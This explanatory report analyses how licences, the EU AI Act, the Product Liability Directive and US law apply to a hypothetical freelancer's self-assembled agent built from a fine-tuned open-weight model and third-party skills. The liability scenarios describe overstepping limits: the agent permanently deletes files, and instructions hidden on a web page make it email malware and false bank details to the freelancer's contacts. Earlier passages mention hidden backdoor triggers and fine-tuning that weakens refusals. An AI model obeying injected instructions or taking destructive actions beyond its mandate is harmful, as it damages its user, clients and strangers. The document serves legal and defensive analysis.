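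Developers also report little use of the simpler measures. The reviewers examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, ways of tracing copies, or a staged release, in which a small group uses the model before the developer publishes the weights. Some developers may have taken these steps without reporting them, but people downstream cannot rely on safeguards they don't know about.

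### What Nora could check in an hour

Nora could make several useful checks without special equipment:

- She could compare the hash of her model file with the one on the redistributor's page. A match would show that the download is intact, but not that the model is safe.
- She could follow the links from that page to the hobbyist's and the developer's, and see whether they agree about the model's ancestry and whether anyone has signed the files.
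- She could read the instructions in her three skills and look for commands, outside web addresses and requests to install something else. She might need help with any scripts.
- She could run OpenClaw's settings audit, turn on the sandbox and require approval for outgoing mail, then ask the assistant to email her to confirm that the approval prompt appears.
- She could send herself 20 emails with harmless hidden instructions, such as adding an odd word to a summary. If the assistant ignored all 20, its failure rate on similar emails could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

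Other things are beyond anyone's ability to verify at present, even with much more time:

- Nobody outside the developer can confirm what went into the base model's training data if the developer has not published it. Even with published data, there is no practical way to prove that the weights came from it.
- Nobody can rule out a hidden behaviour in the fine-tune that appears only after a rare phrase. Testing can reveal such a trigger, but a clean result does not prove there isn't one.
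- If a skill fetches instructions from a web address, nobody can guarantee that they will be the same tomorrow.
- Nobody can test how the assistant will behave with the memory it will have in six months.

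## Duties set in advance by licences, platform terms and regulation

Nora and the people who supplied her components can skip all of these checks unless a contract or a law requires them. Some of the rules that bind them are private, such as a model's licence or a website's terms, and others come from governments. Both kinds apply before anything goes wrong, whereas claims for compensation come afterwards.

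### Licences and platform terms

Many developers of open-weight models use the Apache License 2.0, a permissive licence first written for software. It imposes no duties on someone who only runs the model. Anyone who passes on a changed version must keep the original notices and add "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". If Nora's base model has this licence, the hobbyist must disclose that the model has changed, but doesn't have to explain how or test the result.

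Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models sets more conditions, requiring users to obey the law and follow a policy that bans fraud, malware and many other uses. The policy also requires them to tell end users about "any known dangers of your AI system", but a hobbyist who never tests a fine-tune has no known dangers to report. Meta's policies for later Llama versions also forbid people to intentionally remove safety measures. A hobbyist would not break that rule if training on good prose happened to weaken the model's refusals.

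The table compares these licences with the rules of a registry, a skill marketplace and a hosted model.

| Rules | What they ask of Nora | Whether they follow a copy | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache License 2.0 | Nothing for private use; notices if she shares the model | Yes, through the notices | Whoever holds the rights |
| Llama 3.1 licence | To obey the law and Meta's use policy | Yes, if each distributor passes the licence on | Meta |
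| Hugging Face's terms | To follow the site's content rules | No | Hugging Face, by removing files or closing accounts |
| ClawHub's terms | Very little, unless she publishes a skill | No | ClawHub, by removing skills or banning accounts |
| OpenAI's terms for hosted models | To avoid harmful uses and leave the safeguards alone | There is no copy | OpenAI, by suspending her account |

Skills on ClawHub carry a licence called MIT No Attribution, which lets anyone use them "without restriction". Unlike the ordinary MIT licence, it does not require people who copy a work to keep its author's notice. A copied skill therefore need not name its author, which makes a fault harder to trace.

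On paper, restrictions on use still apply when a model is shared or modified. Meta requires anyone who redistributes Llama, or a model built on it, to include the licence. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, written for the image model Stable Diffusion, goes further by requiring distributors to put its restrictions in their own terms "as an enforceable provision" and by applying those restrictions to new models trained to imitate the original. A merge has to satisfy the licences of all its source models. If one of them allows only non-commercial use, Nora could not properly use the merge for her clients' invoices, even if the merge were safe.

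In practice the terms often don't reach the end user. Meta asks people to accept its licence before they download Llama from its official Hugging Face page, but a redistributor's page usually has no such step. Nora's app fetched the compressed copy for her, so she may never have seen a licence. Courts are generally more willing to enforce terms that someone clicked to accept than terms that were only posted on a site.

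Copyright could help developers here, because a rights holder can sue someone who copies a work without permission, even without a contract between them. But it is unclear whether copyright covers weights, because it protects what people create and a training program computes weights automatically. If weights aren't protected, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it.

A developer would also have to find out what Nora's assistant was doing on her own computer, and would have little reason to sue a freelance translator. Hugging Face and ClawHub can act without going to court, but only against content on their own sites. OpenAI can monitor its hosted models and cut off a user who bypasses what its terms call "protective measures or safety mitigations". Private rules are therefore easiest to enforce on hosted models, where the provider already has the most control.

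These rules mainly cover misuse and copying. None of them requires anyone to test a component after changing it, or to test a combination of components. Nora cannot use them to demand a fix from the hobbyist, and her clients are not parties to them.

### Providers, deployers and personal use

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. Besides providers, it regulates *deployers*, the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, deployers' duties do not apply to individuals using AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity".

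Nora uses her assistant for clients' mail and invoices, so if she works in the EU she is a deployer. She would qualify for the exemption if she used it only to plan holidays. Being a deployer changes little for her, because most of a deployer's duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. The European Commission cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

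The provider of Nora's assistant is harder to identify. The Commission treats an agent as an AI system that typically contains a general-purpose model. OpenClaw's maintainers supply a program that works with many models, and the model's developer supplies no agent program, so the two first become a system on Nora's computer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a provider can be someone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use.

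On a literal reading, then, Nora could be both provider and deployer. The Austrian regulator RTR confirms that one person can hold several roles at once. This reading is open to doubt because she has never put a name on her assistant, and lawmakers probably had in mind companies that build their own tools. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Nora does the work of an integrator but has the resources of an ordinary user. The exemption for personal use covers only deployers' duties, so it might not help a private assembler who counted as a provider.

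If Nora is a provider, the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are what mainly affect her. Providers have to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Nora could probably meet this requirement by having her assistant say that it is an AI in every message it writes to a client. The law firm Paul, Weiss says a disclosure hidden in terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, which would be much harder for Nora.

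### Open-source exemptions

The Act has separate open-source exemptions for systems and for models. The exemption for systems frees OpenClaw's maintainers from most duties that might otherwise apply. It does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or the transparency rules. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, describes this exemption as surprisingly limited.

The rules for models apply only to *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a language model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train. The provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

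Providers can skip the documentation if anyone may freely obtain, use, change and share the model, and if the weights and basic information about it are public. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users does not qualify, so Meta cannot use the exemption for the Llama 3.1 models, whose licence sets that limit at 700 million monthly users. A licence can still qualify if it includes proportionate restrictions that protect public safety. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for all providers.

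The exemption also does not apply to the most advanced models, those with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Providers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. Nora's base model is far too small to be in this group. Its developer has to keep some records at most, and the Act does not require the developer to train the model to refuse anything.

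### When a new purpose brings new duties

Under Article 25, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over as its provider (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*). The same applies to anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

If Nora asked her assistant to rank translators who had applied to work for her, she would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though she had changed no component. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a similar example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant. The case is less clear if staff rank the candidates themselves and only ask the assistant to summarise their CVs.

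CERRE considers this part of Article 25 a poor fit for agents, because an agent can take on a high-risk task without anyone choosing that purpose for it. It also describes a hospital that uses four separately approved AI systems from different companies. A routine update to one changes the risk scores that two others rely on. The system that warns of a patient's decline may then work less well, although nobody has changed it. No single system has changed substantially, so it is unclear who has to reassess the combination. This resembles the compositional failures that researchers found in agents, but the hospital is subject to much stricter rules than Nora is.

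The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems partly address the problem. Some systems in sensitive areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they do only a narrow or preparatory task. Paul, Weiss explains that an agent does not qualify for this exemption just because each of its parts would, since regulators will look at the whole. A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by banning all high-risk uses in its terms of service if its own documentation makes those uses foreseeable.

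The provider of a high-risk system needs information from its suppliers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) discusses Article 25(4), which sets out what suppliers of tools and components owe the provider. Article 25(4) exempts those who publish them under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Nora's three skill authors would therefore owe her nothing under this rule, even if her system became high-risk.

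### The one-third threshold for modifiers

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines address this in paragraphs 60 to 71. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under them, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

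For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute C from the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is there because each token needs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the developer trained Nora's 8-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens, and the hobbyist fine-tuned it on 10 million:

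- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tune is 500,000 times below the threshold. Both models have the same number of parameters, so reaching the threshold would mean training on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the amount used to train the original model. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, at the speed the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the fine-tune would take about 16 minutes and reaching the threshold would take about 15 years.

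A modifier who does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. Even the lower threshold is about 69,000 times what the hobbyist used.

The next table applies the formula to other changes to the same model. One row uses the 300 million tokens with which O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore knowledge they had filtered out of their models. Another uses the smallest telecommunications dataset that Djuhera and colleagues used, at an assumed 1,000 tokens per question-answer pair.

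| Change | Training compute | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | At the threshold |
| 300 million tokens on a subject the developer left out | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 17,000 |
| 10 million tokens of good prose | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 |
| 80 questions and answers | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | More than 60 million |
| Rounding to 4 bits, or editing the weights without training | None | – |

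The one-third test is harder to apply to merged models. Averaging two models takes almost no computing, but the Commission counts the training behind all the combined weights when it estimates a merged model's cumulative compute. It does not explain whether this also applies to the one-third test. If it did, merging two separately trained models of equal size would by itself cross the threshold. But most merges combine fine-tunes of the same base model, so the extra compute would usually still be tiny.

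A modifier who crosses the threshold has fairly light duties, because they cover only the change and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet all the requirements for such models.

Nora's hobbyist may also be outside these rules because the Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge, and sharing a fine-tune for fun may not count. This is not certain, because the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. A company that pays a hobbyist to make a model and releases it under its own name would be the provider if the change to the original model was large enough. Hugging Face would not be the provider, because the Commission gives that role to whoever developed and uploaded the model.

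Below the threshold, it is unclear whether anyone must update the model's documentation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the developer what they changed. Orrick suggests that developers require this by contract, along with rights to inspect the modifier's work and compensation for any fines. Such conditions could disqualify an open-weight developer from the open-source exemption, and a developer cannot easily negotiate with thousands of strangers. Orrick also finds it unclear whether several small changes count together toward the threshold, which matters when someone fine-tunes a model that has already been fine-tuned.

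### Why the Commission uses compute

The Commission chose a compute threshold because compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. In its view, a change on this scale probably involves enough new data to make a copyright policy and a training summary worthwhile. In models with systemic risk, such a change could also create dangers that the original developer could not reasonably foresee. The threshold is relative so that people who modify small models are treated the same as people who modify large ones.

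The Commission also wanted to spare small businesses. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do and that few modifiers currently reach the threshold. It expects more to reach it as modifications use more compute.

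These are reasonable grounds for deciding who should write documentation, but much weaker grounds for deciding whose changes could make a model unsafe, because the loss of refusals depends heavily on what the new examples contain, as Fraser and colleagues found. Compute can even mislead, since adding safety examples to the data, as Djuhera and colleagues did, takes slightly more computing but leaves the model safer.

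A threshold based on measured safety would have problems too, because refusal scores vary between runs and between judges. A hobbyist could not know before training which side of the threshold the model would fall on, whereas compute can be estimated in advance without running any tests.

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the threshold can miss changes that use little computing but greatly alter a model's risks. They stress that the threshold is only an indication, and that the main question is still whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. This could matter for the largest open-weight models, because someone who removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk may change that risk a great deal with hardly any computing. The European Commission could in principle treat that person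 as a provider. In its published answers to common questions, however, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only "in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third threshold.

Even the broader test offers little in a case like Nora's, because a weaker tendency to refuse is not obviously a change in generality or capabilities, and the model has no systemic risk in the legal sense. If the Commission lowered the threshold far enough to include her hobbyist, the main duties would be to publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Nora might then learn what was in the dataset, but nobody would have to test the model.

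### The current timetable

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, though a recall would not reach Nora's copy. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

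So far the AI Office has concentrated on model developers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) and opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office is unlikely to spend much time on individual hobbyists, even if the rules come to cover them.

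The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. If Nora started ranking translators tomorrow, she would have about a year before most of a provider's duties applied to her.

The omnibus also added a ban that applies directly to some modifiers. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, and open-source release is no defence. A Hugging Face Space for undressing people in images would be covered, because it is a complete system that visitors can use. It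 is less certain that the ban covers an adapter that reproduces one real person's body, because the Act treats a model as a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

The Commission's guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, planned for the second or third quarter of 2026, are still pending. They could settle whether an individual who assembles an agent for their own work is its provider, and who has to reassess a combination when only one part of it changes.

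### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. It sets out the position of open-source developers in more detail than the AI Act does, dividing them into manufacturers, stewards and contributors.

A *manufacturer* develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, whether or not it charges money. Manufacturers have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. They also have to check the components they use, including free ones written by volunteers, and report any weakness they find to whoever maintains the component. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

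An *open-source software steward* is an organisation that provides lasting support for free software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot be fined for breaking the rules. OpenClaw's founder announced in February 2026 that the project would move to a foundation, which could qualify as a steward. The definition covers only organisations, so a lone volunteer could not qualify.

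People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the law. People who publish free software without making money from it generally have none either, which would include Nora's skill authors if they write skills as a hobby. A website does not automatically become a distributor by hosting free software.

This arrangement works well when a company builds a product from volunteers' code. If a shop sold Nora a computer with a ready-made assistant under its own brand, the shop would be the manufacturer and would have to check every part. But Nora made the same assistant herself and does not market it, so she is not a manufacturer. The volunteers' exemptions still apply, but there is no company to check the parts.

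The law also would not cover some of her problems even if it applied. It defines software as computer code, which describes a harness better than a file of weights. Because the law is about security, a weakness that lets a hidden instruction take over her assistant could count as a vulnerability, but the assistant's own mistake, such as deleting unpaid invoices, probably would not.

### Frontier-model laws in US states

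California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

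The law counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model would therefore not normally qualify. The threshold is about 200 million times the computing that Nora's hobbyist used, and about 140 times what the original developer of her model used.

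New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at large developers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a larger one's outputs, but only if the computing cost more than $5 million. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to regulating people who modify models. It would have made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

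Another Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, does reach modifiers, although it is not a frontier-model law. It requires large providers of tools that generate images, video or audio to include hidden labels in the output. When a provider licenses such a tool to others, the licence must require them to keep the labelling function. A provider that learns that someone has disabled it must revoke that person's licence within 96 hours. From January 2027, sites that offer models for download also may not knowingly supply systems that do not add these labels. The law relies on providers to enforce the labelling rule through their licences, so enforcement depends on the provider finding out about the change.

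## Who pays after harm

A regulator can fine a company that ignores its duties, but the fine does not compensate the victim. To get compensation, a victim has to find someone who is legally liable, and the loss has to be of a kind that the law covers.

Suppose that Nora lives in the EU and three things go wrong:

- While tidying her documents folder, her assistant permanently deletes a finished translation and ten years of family photographs.
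- Hidden instructions on a web page make the assistant email an infected file to everyone in her address book. A retired teacher who once asked Nora for a quote opens it and loses private photographs. In the same attack, a client receives false bank details and pays €4,000 to a criminal.
- Nora publishes her setup for others to copy. Her friend Sam installs it, and his copy deletes the only recordings of his late father.

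### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if the manufacturers were careful. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. *Placing on the market* means commercially supplying a product in the EU for the first time, whether for money or free. *Putting into service* means using a product commercially for the first time when nobody has placed it on the market before. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

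The components on Nora's computer today came out earlier, so the previous directive, from 1985, still governs them. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software, so the three cases assume that all her components came out in 2027.

Article 4 of the new directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product. According to the recitals, which explain the articles, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The harness is clearly software, and a court would probably treat a file of weights as software too, even though it does nothing without another program.

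Skills are harder to classify because the recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A court might see a skill without scripts as a short manual, although an agent will carry it out much as a computer runs a program.

### Which losses count

Article 6 limits compensation to certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
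| Private photographs or recordings | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Nora's translations and invoices | No, because she uses them for work |
| Files used for both work and private life | No |
| A damaged computer used for both | Yes |
| The defective assistant itself | No |
| The client's €4,000 | Not on its own |
| A confidential contract forwarded to a stranger | Not on its own |

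The recitals list pure economic loss and privacy infringements among the harms that cannot trigger liability by themselves. Stolen money alone therefore does not count, although an injured person can also claim lost income. Only individuals can claim, so a corporate client would get nothing in any of these cases.

These limits matter because the most likely failures of Nora's assistant, such as leaking mail or quoting one client's fee to another, cause losses that the directive doesn't cover. The damage to Scott Shambaugh's reputation would not be covered either, unless the attack had also caused a medically recognised psychological condition.

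### When Nora loses her own files

Nora can claim for the photographs but not for the translation, and she still needs a defendant. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This rules out the hobbyist, the redistributor and the skill authors if they make no money from their work. It probably also rules out OpenClaw's maintainers if a non-profit foundation runs the project, because the recitals treat supply by non-profits as generally non-commercial.

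Nora could argue that weights published without their training code are not open-source software. That argument would rarely help her, because Article 11 also exempts manufacturers who never placed their product on the market. She would have a better claim if the hobbyist charged for downloads, or collected users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

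The base model's developer is the most promising defendant, at least if it is a company. A company that publishes a free model to attract customers to its paid services probably acts commercially, but the directive does not settle this.

Nora would then have to prove that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7(2)(d), courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the model. A developer that promotes a model for use in agents therefore cannot defend it as if it would always run alone. This provision is the closest the directive comes to addressing compositional failure. A developer can easily foresee that users will give such a model a tool for deleting files, but an odd interaction between a hobbyist's fine-tune and three strangers' skills is much harder to foresee.

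The directive makes some of this easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works inside. But Nora also has to decide which of seven suppliers to blame, and evidence that the whole assistant was probably defective doesn't show that the base model was.

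The developer could also defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release, for instance during the hobbyist's training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a practical check, which is to give the original model the same task if someone has kept a copy. If it behaves properly under standard test conditions, it is reasonable to blame the customisation. In Nora's case this check would be weak evidence unless someone repeated it many times, because a model's output varies from run to run. The original model would also need the same skills and memory.

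Nora could reply by pointing to the developer's licence. Article 11(2) takes this defence away when the defect comes from a substantial modification "within the manufacturer's control", and Article 4(5) defines control to include authorising other people's modifications. The Apache licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, the directive could make an open-weight developer liable for changes made by people it doesn't know.

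A court might well reject this reading. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's component just by making it technically possible to add one, or by not prohibiting it. A general licence is closer to that situation than to approval of a particular change. But the recital concerns added components, and a licence is an express permission. The text does not clearly settle the question, which could matter a great deal to companies that publish weights.

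Even if Nora wins, Article 13 lets the court reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. If recovering the photographs costs €2,000 and the court considers her half responsible because she left the sandbox off, she would receive €1,000. The developer could not rely on a disclaimer in its licence, because Article 15 makes such terms ineffective against an injured person. A warning in the documentation might support the argument that Nora was careless, but it would not make a defective model safe.

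### When a stranger is harmed

The teacher can also sue the model's developer for the lost photographs, and is in a better position than Nora. Under Article 13, neither the attacker's actions nor Nora's carelessness reduces what the developer owes the teacher, because Nora and the attacker are both third parties. Article 11 also contains a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time, but it would probably fail because prompt injection is a well-known weakness. The developer would do better to argue that the public is not entitled to expect a small, free model to resist every attack.

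The teacher could also try suing Nora. Under Article 4(10)(c), someone who makes a product for their own use is a manufacturer. This normally creates no liability, because a person who builds something for private use neither places it on the market nor puts it into service. But Nora uses her assistant for her business, so on a literal reading she put it into service commercially. She would then be strictly liable to the teacher, even if she had taken every reasonable precaution.

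Nora could also be liable for defects in components she did not write. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that builds volunteers' software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, while the volunteers are exempt. If Nora counts as a manufacturer, the base model's developer gains another defence, because under Article 11(1)(f) a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The developer could blame Nora for giving the model unrestricted access to email, which might leave her as the only defendant.

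Courts may not go this far. The recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products put into service, and a court may not regard choosing parts from a few websites as developing a product. If Nora used the assistant only to plan holidays, the claim against her would fail anyway.

If the court holds both Nora and the developer liable, Article 12 lets the teacher recover the full amount from either. The developer would be the obvious choice because it is more likely to have the money. The developer could then ask Nora for a contribution under national law.

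The developer may be outside the EU, as many developers of open-weight models are. For ordinary goods, the directive then allows a claim against the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if neither exists, the company that stored and dispatched the product. A downloaded model may have none of these. A platform such as Hugging Face is liable only if an average consumer would think it supplied the product itself or controlled the supplier, and it fails to name a responsible business within a month. The hobbyist's name is on the model's page, so the platform is unlikely to be liable.

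The directive gives the client who lost €4,000 no claim against anyone, but it leaves other claims under national law in place. The client could sue Nora for breach of contract, or for negligence if national law allows recovery of purely financial losses. For negligence, the client would have to prove that Nora was careless, for instance by letting an assistant that reads strangers' web pages send mail without her approval. If personal data had leaked, the people affected might also have a claim under the EU's data protection law.

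### When a friend copies the setup

Nora's package contains her model, settings, three skills and persona file. If she shares it free under an open licence simply to be helpful, the exclusion for non-commercial software applies, so Sam cannot claim against her under the directive. She is supplying it commercially if she charges €5, and may be if she offers it free on her business website to attract clients.

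As a commercial supplier, Nora would be the manufacturer of the package and would be liable for defects in every component she included. She could not avoid this liability by making Sam download a skill separately. The recitals give the example of a smart television that the manufacturer presents as including a video app. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the app even if the customer has to download it from another company. Merely recommending a skill would not make her liable.

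Sam's copy also changes after he installs it. Suppose it deleted the recordings because of a note it had saved months after installation. Nora could argue that the defect did not exist when she published the package. But courts must consider a product's ability to learn, and the recitals state that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

Nora may also keep some control over Sam's copy, because under Article 4(5) a manufacturer who can still supply updates retains control of the product. If she learned of a dangerous flaw and did not supply the update needed to make the product safe, she could be liable. She would have a defence if she published the fix and Sam never installed it.

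The next table shows who might have to pay under the directive, assuming in each case that the claimant can prove a defect.

| Loss | Everyone acts non-commercially | Only the base model's developer acts commercially | Nora also acts commercially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's photographs | Nobody | The developer | The developer |
| The teacher's photographs | Nobody | The developer | The developer and perhaps Nora |
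| The client's €4,000 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Sam's recordings | Nobody | The developer | The developer and Nora |

Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot find anyone liable, but Article 8 does not require them to. Such a scheme would not cover the client's €4,000 either, because it would cover only damage that the directive recognises.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

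Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer. The rule could apply to a company that sells access to a fine-tuned model, but it would not apply to a hobbyist who shares one for fun.

Hacker and Holweg argue that businesses that substantially modify general-purpose models fall under this rule. They want the same dividing line as the AI Act, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer. Their proposed test combines a compute threshold with a check for new or increased risks.

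Under the directive, product safety rules come first in defining a substantial modification. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial when it increases risk and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. A fine-tune could meet this test even if it used far too little computing to matter under the AI Act. But a developer who publishes weights can easily foresee that people will fine-tune them. The more thoroughly the developer's risk assessment covers such changes, the less likely a modifier is to become the manufacturer.

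Someone who modifies a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the change did not affect. A person who wrote a separate skill might be able to prove this, but it would be much harder for someone who had fine-tuned or quantised the whole model.

### Product liability in the United States

In the United States, product liability comes mainly from state law. Strict liability generally applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products, so it usually doesn't cover hobbyists, much as in Europe.

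The *component-parts doctrine* protects companies that supply a sound part to someone who builds it into a dangerous product. Under the version in the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of the law, a supplier is liable in two situations: the part itself is defective and causes the harm, or the supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the product and the integration makes the product defective.

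The doctrine leaves a gap for compositional failures. The developer of Nora's base model had no part in assembling her system, so a victim would have to show that the model itself was defective. If every component was sound and only the combination was unsafe, the victim could not show that, and Nora was the only person who took part in the integration.

Sellers can also defend themselves by showing that someone substantially modified the product after it left their hands. The details vary, and some states still hold the seller liable if the change was foreseeable. A developer who publishes weights for people to alter can hardly claim that alteration was unforeseeable, though it might not have foreseen a particular change. In Nora's case, the parties could argue about at least two changes, the fine-tuning and the compression.

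*Negligence* applies to everyone, including volunteers and users. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. The teacher's strongest claim might be against Nora, because OpenClaw's documentation warns users about small models that read untrusted messages. A claim against the hobbyist would be harder, because the hobbyist may be impossible to identify and a court might decide that a hobbyist owes no duty to someone two steps removed, even if publishing an untested fine-tune was careless. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the client would probably have to rely on a contract with Nora.

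Most open licences offer the work "as is". The Apache licence disclaims warranties and excludes most liability for damages. These terms could defeat a warranty claim by Nora and might limit her other claims, but they do not bind the teacher, who never agreed to them. Courts generally do not let such terms block product liability claims for physical injury. They are more willing to enforce them against claims for financial loss, which Nora is more likely to suffer.

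### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest American case concerns a finished product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell, who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let all her claims proceed except intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

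The defendants had argued that the app was not a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) compares the judge's reasoning with that in social media addiction litigation, where plaintiffs challenged the platforms' design, not other people's posts. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the Florida court similarly accepted that the app's alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

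The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the manufacturer of a component. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main allegations, which were that Google first built the underlying model, "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app, and gave Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure. Garcia also alleged that this integration made the app defective. Google denied designing or managing the app or any part of it.

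At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not find Google liable. It also depended on a close relationship between the two companies. A developer that publishes weights and never hears from the people who download them has no such relationship with them. The ruling would help a plaintiff more against a developer that helps a particular company fit its model into an app.

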